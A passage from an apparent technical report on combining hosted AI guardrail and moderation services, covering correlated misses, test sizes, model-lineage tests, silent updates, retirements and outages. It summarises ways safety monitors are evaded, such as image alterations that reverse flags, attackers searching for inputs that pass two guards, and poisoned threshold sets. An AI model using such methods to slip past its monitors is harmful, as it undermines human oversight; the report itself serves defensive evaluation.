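| Lakera | 38 | 33 |

OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective and Azure caught about 10% to 50% of the harmful conversations. Lakera caught slightly more but flagged nearly as many of the corrected conversations.

Le Jeune and colleagues don't report which conversations each service missed, but the totals limit how much the misses could overlap. OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective must have missed at least 53 of the same conversations out of 68, and about 54 would be expected if their misses were unrelated. Azure also missed between 20 and 35 of the conversations that both of them missed. OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective together therefore caught at most 15 that Azure missed, and possibly none.

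Many of these misses probably occurred because neither OpenAI's nor Perspective's categories cover false statements. Misinformation accounted for more than a third of the incidents, as when Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. Another general moderation service would probably have the same gap. GPT-4o, given the researchers' list of harms, flagged 61 of the harmful conversations and 5 of the corrected ones. But it had an advantage because the researchers derived that list from the same incidents and GPT-4o had itself drafted the corrected conversations.

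*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori et al., 2026) compared services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google on 1,000 pornographic images. OpenAI's let 88 through, Amazon's 38 and Google's 15, so at most 15 images got past all three. The audit included no harmless images, and Google's service may have let the fewest through partly because it flags images more readily overall.

One simple change to the images reversed 44% of Amazon's flags, 8% of OpenAI's and 6% of Google's. This audit also doesn't report which images got past more than one service, but its totals are enough to show a benefit from combining vendors. At least 423 altered images got past Amazon's service, and at most about 77 of them could also have got past Google's.

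A different kind of change, adjustable in strength, affected all three services. At one strength it reversed 46% of Amazon's flags, 32% of Google's and 30% of OpenAI's. Between none and about a third of those images could have got past both Google's and OpenAI's services. The type of content also matters. The change that reversed 8% of OpenAI's flags on pornography reversed 35% on a set that also included violence and self-harm.

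### Comparing errors on a private test set

A deployer can get the missing item-level results by sending the same labelled messages to both services and recording every verdict. This works even if the services return only "safe" or "unsafe". The test also needs harmless messages, so the deployer can compare the pair with a single service at the same false positive rate.

The test set should be private because a vendor may have trained its service on public ones. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, also published the Civil Comments dataset. Perspective ranked comments much more accurately on that dataset than on the other three in the audit. A vendor might also keep and learn from the messages a deployer sends, so the deployer should write new messages for each later test.

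*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares, article by article, the ratings of three services that tell advertisers which news articles are unsafe to advertise beside. The services disagreed on 42% of the 89 articles that all three had rated. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.35.

One pair of these services disagreed about just 14% of articles, but both rated most articles safe, so they would often agree by chance. Two unrelated services that each flag 5% of articles will agree on about 90% of them. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that two services use the same model. Disagreement is also weak evidence that a pair protects well, since two services can disagree about many harmless messages and still miss the same harmful ones.

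A private test can't show why both services missed harmful content. If both allow an image with a threatening caption, they may have judged the caption harmless, or they may have received only the accompanying text. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) acknowledges this limit for third-party guards that a deployer can't inspect. The cause matters because sending the caption as text would fix only the second problem.

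### How many harmful items a test needs

Suppose a deployer sends n harmful messages to two services and none gets past both. The true joint miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The deployer can then be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 harmful messages with no joint misses, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. Any joint miss raises the number needed.

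| Joint misses found | 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate | Harmful messages needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

RealHarm has 68 conversations, so even if two services had together caught every one, the test could only have shown that their joint miss rate was below about 4%.

A large overlap in misses is easier to detect than a small one. If each service misses 10% of harmful messages, a test of 300 should produce about 3 joint misses if the misses are unrelated and about 15 if the correlation between them (φ) is 0.43. If φ is 0.1, the expected number is about 6, but unrelated misses can easily produce that many by chance. Services that miss fewer messages need much larger tests. If two services each miss 1% independently, their joint miss rate is 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low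 would take 30,000 harmful messages.

These calculations assume that the messages are a random sample of the harmful content the deployer cares about. Three thousand rewordings of 100 requests provide much less information than 3,000 separate requests. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for messages that pass both services. If 1% of the 3,000 messages are harmless but mislabeled as harmful, two perfect services will appear to have 30 joint misses. The deployer can correct this by rereading only the messages that both services passed.

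Finding enough harmful messages in real traffic is difficult because those that both services miss never appear among the flagged messages. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful and 5% of those get past both services, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 passed messages to find one. Most deployers will therefore need to write or buy test messages, which may differ from what their users send.

### Estimating a hidden guard's correctness

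Another AI model could help choose which of a guard's verdicts people should check. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this idea in *CorrectGuard* at Microsoft, which itself sells a hosted guard. Their evaluator model takes a message and a guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. It learns from labelled examples and needs no access to the guard's workings.

The researchers used 13 datasets and three open guards as stand-ins for hidden ones. They tested the evaluator on each dataset after giving it examples only from the other twelve. The table shows the best results, which came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt.

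| Guard | Verdicts that were correct | Evaluator's predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

If the evaluator had predicted that every verdict was correct, it would have matched the first column. It therefore identified many errors, but it helped most with the weakest guard.

Other versions of the evaluator estimated the probability that each verdict was correct, so the researchers could rank the verdicts. For each guard, the best ranking picked out between 38% and 52% of the verdicts with an error rate of 15%. But even the best-calibrated version gave probabilities that differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for ranking verdicts but not for estimating a guard's overall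 accuracy.

A deployer could use such a ranking to choose which passed messages to review first. An evaluator that marks a "safe" verdict as wrong is in effect flagging the message, so it works much like a third guard. It could miss the same harmful messages as the two services, and the ranking would then put those last, so the deployer should also review some passed messages at random.

### Testing whether two services use the same model

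Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two interfaces serve the same language model. The tester sends both the same prompts, collects about ten replies to each prompt and counts how often two replies have the same character or token in the same position. The test then calculates

distance = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

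If interfaces A and B serve the same model with the same settings, a reply from A should match a reply from B as often as two replies from the same interface match each other, so the distance between the two sets of replies should be close to zero. In tests that cost less than a dollar each, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models gave different outputs from the versions Meta had released.

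The test loses most of its power on a guard that returns only a label. If two services always answer "unsafe" to the same message, the distance between their replies is zero, even if they use different models. The deployer learns something only from messages on which the verdicts differ, and two unrelated but accurate guards will agree on most easy messages.

Two services can give different verdicts even if they use the same model, because one vendor may set a lower threshold for flagging. In that case, the stricter service will flag every message the other one flags. If this holds across hundreds of borderline messages in the same category, the two services may well share a model.

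A shared model is easier to detect when services return scores. A reseller can round or rescale another vendor's scores, but the messages will stay in almost the same order. Two services that rank 500 borderline messages in exactly the same order almost certainly use the same model.

A deployer may also suspect that a service uses a particular open model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests for this by comparing the hidden model with a reference model that the tester can run. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the hidden model's reply among the reference model's own replies. The test requires generated text, which most hosted guards don't return. A provider can also make detection harder by switching models for only some requests.

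*FBI* (2022) describes a method better suited to services that return only labels. It identifies a hidden classifier by sending it ordinary inputs that a set of known models label differently. A deployer could run several open guards, find messages on which they disagree, and check which guard's verdicts the hosted service matches. This works best when the hidden guard is one of the candidates and uses the same settings.

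All these methods test whether two models are the same, which is a much narrower question than whether they are independent. Gao and colleagues could usually detect fine-tuning even when it consisted of a single pass through 1,000 examples. If two vendors fine-tuned the same base model slightly differently, their guards could therefore test as different despite having nearly everything in common.

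### Inferring common ancestry from outputs

Models with a common origin often give similar answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 general models for one-word answers, such as a random number, colour or animal, in four languages. Each model had a distinctive pattern of answers, and comparing these patterns identified a model's family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Bruckner couldn't distinguish the answers of one company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, from those of an open Qwen model.

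This method shows that a brand name can hide a model's origin, but a deployer who used it to identify a model's family would be wrong about two times in five. The method can also make one model look like two. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers offering supposedly the same model gave answers as different as those of unrelated models. Bruckner excluded guards from the study, and a service that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" can't respond to a request to name a random animal. A hosted guard that explains its verdicts in writing would give a tester more to compare.

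Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a test that compares two models' predictions and uses unrelated models to estimate how much similarity occurs by chance. The test can link two models but can't show which came from the other. A guard's score is at best one such probability per message, so it contains much less information. *TokenPrint* (2026) recommends using similar outputs to form hypotheses about ancestry, then checking them with targeted tests.

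In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) could recognise known open guard models and their fine-tuned versions inside AI products, but they left open how to recognise fully proprietary guards.

Even a reliable test of whether two guards descend from the same base model would reveal only part of what they share. Two vendors might use unrelated base models but get their training labels from the same teacher model. Similar verdicts could come from those labels or from both guards being right. Shared errors on unusual messages are stronger evidence of a common source, especially if other guards judge those messages correctly.

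### Subcontractors, contracts and owners

Some details of a service's origins appear in legal documents. Under EU data-protection law, a company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before using a subcontractor, known as a subprocessor, so many vendors publish a list of subprocessors. A guard vendor that lists OpenAI, for example, may send customers' messages to an OpenAI model.

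Subprocessor lists often give too little detail about what each subprocessor does. A vendor that lists Microsoft may use Microsoft's content filter or may only rent its servers. If it only rents servers, a Microsoft outage could still take the guard down, even if the guard's model is unrelated to Microsoft's. The lists also omit important connections. A vendor that runs Llama Guard on its own servers sends no customer data to Meta, so Meta won't appear. A company whose model only labelled the training data won't appear either.

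A deployer can ask about these gaps before signing a contract. The most useful questions are:

- Which base model and version does the guard use?
- Which people, AI models and public datasets supplied its training labels?
- Does any other company's model judge customers' messages, even as a backup?
- Will the vendor announce changes to any of these in advance?
- May the customer test the service and compare it with a competitor's?

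Vendors' answers can show that two services share an origin, whether the services return labels, scores or text, but they are weaker evidence of independence. A vendor may refuse to answer, and a reseller may not know what its supplier uses. Even an honest vendor may not know which AI model labelled a public dataset it bought or downloaded. Public documents rarely supply this information. Of the five services Hartmann and colleagues audited, only Perspective's documents discussed where its training data came from.

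Ownership is easier to check. Large security companies have bought several start-ups that sell guards. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, F5 bought CalypsoAI and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. A deployer who buys other security products from one of these companies may therefore depend on that company more than the guard's brand suggests.

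Services with the same owner can fail on different inputs. At least 40% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen got past Google's Perspective but were caught by Google's text moderation service, which also flagged many more harmless statements. Different companies can also sell the same guard, as UiPath does with Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

A product can also contain another company's model. Protect AI's LLM Guard, for example, combines several checks, and its toxicity check uses a classifier from Unitary. Deployers can see this because LLM Guard is open source. They can't tell from a closed product's brand or owner which parts came from elsewhere, so they have to ask.

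### Independent audits

An auditor with confidential access to both vendors' models and training records could answer most of the remaining questions. Competing vendors are unlikely to show each other this material, but both might show it to the same auditor. The auditor could then report, without revealing the details, whether the guardrail models share a base model or a source of labels.

An auditor with access to the models' weights (their internal parameters) can test directly for common ancestry, regardless of what the services return to customers. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) takes this approach. In one of its tests, three models derived from a common original scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 for relatedness, while seven independently trained models all scored below 0.00005.

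*Training Leaves Traces* counts a model trained to imitate another's outputs as unrelated, because it inherits none of the original's weights. Two guards that learned from the same teacher's labels could therefore look unrelated from their weights. The auditor would need the training records to find the teacher, and would still have to run both guards on the same harmful messages to measure how often both miss the same message.

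Few deployers can demand an audit like this. Standard security audits, such as SOC 2 reports, examine how a vendor protects data and keeps its service running, but usually not where its models came from. A large customer could make such an audit a condition of its contract, and should require a new one when the vendor changes the model.

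## The record of silent updates, retirements and outages of hosted guards

A test of two hosted guards covers only the versions running that day. Either vendor can later replace its model, which leaves the deployer with an untested pair, or retire the service or have an outage, which leaves only one guard.

### Pinned versions and aliases

A pinned version, which OpenAI calls a snapshot, is a model name that always refers to the same model. An alias such as "latest" refers to whichever version the vendor currently supplies, so the model can change even if the deployer's code doesn't. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent.

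The names of aliases can mislead. OpenAI's older text moderation model had one alias ending in "latest" and another ending in "stable", and both came to refer to the same snapshot. OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind the current alias, omni-moderation-latest, but in mid-2026 the alias still referred to the version of 26 September 2024, according to a developer's list in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. A deployer using the alias may see no change for two years and then suddenly get a new model.

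A vendor can also supply a different model from the one requested, as Yang found when testing AI judges on agents' actions. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, and an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 12 of the 50, the switch followed a refusal, and in 2 others the session transcript showed a change of version. In the remaining 36, the only sign of the switch was a field, returned with each call, that names the model that answered.

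The substitutions were also uneven across Yang's three collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one, 50% in another and 32% in the third, so comparing Opus's results across the collections would partly have meant comparing two models. The correlation between Opus's misses and those of the fixed rules was low for both versions.

Yang reached the Claude models through a coding assistant, so the incident doesn't show that hosted guards make such substitutions. But a deployer whose guard returns only a verdict couldn't notice one. Yang's GPT-5.5 verdicts have no version field, so any substitutions among them are now impossible to trace.

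A change of version can greatly affect how many dangerous actions a model misses. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate run. Yang delivered the tasks differently in the two runs but attributes most of the gap to the version.

### How an update moves scores past a fixed threshold

Suppose a deployer flags every message that scores 0.80 or more, including 1% of harmless messages. The vendor then releases a version that scores every message 0.05 higher. The new version ranks messages in the same order, so a benchmark that measures only ranking would show no change. But the application now also flags messages that used to score between 0.75 and 0.80. If 3% of harmless messages fall in that range, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 4% until the deployer raises the threshold. An update that lowers scores reduces false positives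 but misses more harmful messages.

Hartmann describes how Google's Jigsaw unit retrained the Perspective API model without offering pinned versions or publishing a changelog, and its scores fell. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that supplied most of Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models' outputs were the same.

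Hartmann considers the retraining justified because slurs and coded language change over time. The problem for users was not knowing when it happened. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Perspective's maintainers had told users that scores might change unannounced. The paper recommends that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it regularly. Deployers can do the same with their guards.

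Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the same problem in guardrail probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations, like the monitors Karne tested. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the main model without changing the probe or its threshold.

The study made 18 comparisons using 16 public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and how the model received the prompts, so the study can't show which kind of update is safer.

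In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before. AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one, changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

Shire and Kim also used probes on many layers of the models to compare ways of detecting the problem. A check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the updates that doubled or halved the false positive rate. A check that estimated the rate by rescoring stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% and falsely flagged about 10% of the other updates.

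Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 1% in all nine of the first comparisons, without any new labels. But the deployer has to protect those prompts from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts, a threshold that flags 1% depends on the ten highest scores. In a test where harmful prompts with very high scores made up 1% of the stored set, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

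Harmless prompts also can't show whether a guard has become worse at detecting a particular harm. In some of Shire and Kim's tests, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of one harm category without triggering either check. Labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the change, so a deployer should keep both these and harmless prompts for retesting.

Guards that read only text don't depend on the main model's activations, so an update to the main model won't shift their scores in this way. Their scores could still shift when a vendor retrains the guard, unless the vendor adjusts the new scores to match the old ones. Yang saw a similar pattern with a judge from DeepSeek. Its miss rate stayed at about 8% between two rounds of testing, while its false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. Slightly different instructions may explain part of the fall.

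Under the either-flags rule, if an update makes guard A miss more harmful messages, guard B still catches the ones it caught before. But guard B can't offset an update that makes guard A flag more harmless messages. If guard A starts flagging 15% of them, the stack blocks at least 15%. Each vendor therefore adds another source of sudden false alarms.

### Retirements

Pinning a version prevents silent updates only until the vendor retires that version. The table lists the main guard retirements, along with those of two general models that researchers have used as judges.

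| Service | Notice | End date | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-moderation models | 28 April 2025 | 27 October 2025 | omni-moderation |
| Perspective API | By February 2026 | 31 December 2026 | None |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Azure Content Moderator | By February 2024 | 15 March 2027 | Azure AI Content Safety |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* records six months' notice for the company's older moderation models. The pinned version and both aliases, including "stable", stopped working on the same day. Changing the model name in code is easy, but deployers who use scores also have to set new thresholds, because the same score can mean something different in the new model.

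Microsoft gave about three years' notice of Azure Content Moderator's retirement, but much less for older API versions of its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety. In October 2024, Microsoft announced in *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* that support for most of those versions would end on 28 January, apparently of 2025. A deployer's code can therefore stop working even when the service continues.

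In its closing notice for Perspective API, Jigsaw names no successor, offers no migration help, and attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Perspective and Azure Content Moderator were both among the five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024. A deployer who still uses them as a diverse pair will lose both within 11 weeks, although they belong to different companies.

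Vendors also retire general models used as judges, including GPT-4o, which judged chatbot incidents in RealHarm, and GPT-4o mini, which Leong tested against transferred attacks. OpenAI gave three months' notice for both, although its policy sets a six-month minimum for generally available models. OpenAI built its current moderation model on GPT-4o, but that model is not on the retirement list.

A deployer who has fine-tuned GPT-4o mini into a guard will lose that guard on the same day. They also won't be able to train a replacement the same way, because OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

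Whenever a vendor retires a guard, the deployer needs to check that the replacement doesn't use the same model as the remaining guard, and count again how many cases both miss.

### Outages

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returned more errors than usual for about 36 hours on 1 and 2 November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025), which gives no cause. Another incident, on 23 April 2026, lasted a little over an hour before OpenAI restored normal service by adding capacity, according to Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), a third-party copy of OpenAI's status updates.

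Those two notices list only the moderation service, so OpenAI's main models probably kept answering. On 5 March 2026, by contrast, the moderation service and the main models had errors at the same time for about 25 minutes (Pingoru, *API Error Rates*, 2026). An outage that affects only the guard is more dangerous because the main model can still produce harmful replies.

Outages at cloud and network providers can affect many companies at once, but public accounts rarely show whether the affected services included a guard.

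| Provider | Date | Duration | Cause | Guard shown to be affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, US-EAST-1 region | 20 October 2025 | Over 15 hours | Fault in automated address management | No |
| Microsoft, West US region | 7–8 February 2026 | About 20 hours, intermittent | Power interruption at one data centre | Possibly Azure Content Moderator |
| Google, London region | October 2026 | About 6 hours | Power failure | No |

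The duration of the Amazon outage comes from ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). InfoQ (2025) quotes Amazon as blaming a race condition, an error that appears only when automated steps happen in a certain order. The error left other systems unable to find DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and the failure spread to services that depended on it, including the one that starts new servers. A guard vendor that rented servers in that region could therefore have had trouble even if it never used DynamoDB directly.

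Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) is the source for the times and cause of the West US outage. Another Microsoft notice, *Mitigated*, lists Content Moderator among many services with intermittent problems in West US. This notice is undated, so it may or may not describe the same outage.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes the London outage, in which a cable fault cut the main power supply and a control error delayed its return. It also covers a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that lasted about a day and affected Outlook, Teams and dozens of other services, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's guard failed.

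Outages may also become more common. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so administrators have to install fixes more often and with less preparation. If several guard vendors rush to fix the same flaw in the same week, their outages could coincide even if they use different cloud providers.

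### Failing open and failing closed

When a guard doesn't respond, an application that fails open lets the message through unscreened, and one that fails closed blocks it. A homework assistant for children should probably fail closed, while a forum with human moderators might publish posts during an outage and screen them afterwards.

Developers can make this choice by accident. OpenAI lets them request a reply and its moderation scores in one call. According to OpenAI's guide, if the moderation step fails, the main model still generates the reply, and an error appears in place of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops when it finds this error, so it fails closed. An application that blocked replies only when it found an "unsafe" flag would fail open, because a failed check returns no flag.

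With a second guard, the deployer can also continue with whichever guard still works. Protection then falls to the level of that guard. If gpt-oss-safeguard failed in Karne's pairing with WildGuard, for example, the stack would miss about 64% more of the harmful requests that the main model answers, but it would still catch nearly half. The deployer still has to decide whether to fail open or closed if both guards are down.

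### Two services that are each available 99.9% of the time

A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If an application needs answers from two vendors' services with that availability, and their outages happen at different times, traffic stops for about 86 minutes, twice as long as with one vendor.

If an answer from either service is enough, traffic stops only when both are down. If each is down 0.1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down one millionth of the time, or less than three seconds a month.

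| Arrangement | Downtime, independent outages | Downtime, identical outages |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Two services, both must answer | 86 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Two services, either is enough | Under 3 seconds | 43 minutes |

The last column applies if both vendors run in the same cloud region and all their outages come from that region, so the second service adds no availability. A partial overlap also removes most of the gain. If half of each service's downtime comes from a shared region, both will be down together for about 22 minutes a month.

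The formula for joint misses also applies to joint downtime. Because each service is rarely down, even a weak correlation between their outages accounts for most of the time both are down. A φ of 0.1 would raise that time from under 3 seconds to more than 4 minutes.

Monthly averages also hide rare, long outages. During OpenAI's 36-hour incident in November 2025, only some calls to the endpoint failed, and OpenAI didn't publish the share. If every call had failed, the incident would have used up more than four years of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows. A deployer can handle a few minutes of failures by delaying messages and retrying, but it needs a second guard for an incident that lasts a day.

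Vendor diversity can protect much better against disruptions to a hosted guard than against detection errors. Some messages are hard for every vendor's guard, but a fault in OpenAI's software shouldn't cause Amazon's guard to fail, and Google's decision to close Perspective doesn't end Microsoft's service. The deployer can also reduce the remaining risk of simultaneous disruptions by choosing vendors that use different cloud providers or regions, but it can't control which messages are hard.

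### An open guard on the deployer's own machines

A deployer that has downloaded an open guard can keep using the same version indefinitely, and the vendor can't silently change it or switch it off. This is useful when a new version is worse at a particular task, as Llama Guard 4 was at applying rules from the EU's data protection law. The deployer can keep the old version until it has tested the new one, and can run either version as a backup when a hosted guard fails.

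The deployer itself then has to keep the guard running. The deployer's own servers can fail, and a guard on rented servers in the same region as the hosted service could go down in the same outage. The backup also needs enough capacity for all the traffic at once, or it will be overloaded when the hosted guard stops.

An unchanged guard also becomes outdated because it can't learn new slang or coded language. A hosted guard can learn them through updates, but hosting doesn't guarantee such updates. In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation still described its September 2024 moderation model, with test results that covered no newer datasets. Deployers should therefore test both kinds of guard on recent messages.

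A deployer can protect against outages and retirements with two copies of the same open guard, one on its own servers and one rented from a hosting company in another region. The two copies would miss the same messages, but one could take over from the other without a new policy or new thresholds if the host supplies the same version with the same settings. Gao and colleagues found that hosts of Llama models don't always do so, so the deployer should compare the two copies before relying on either as a backup.
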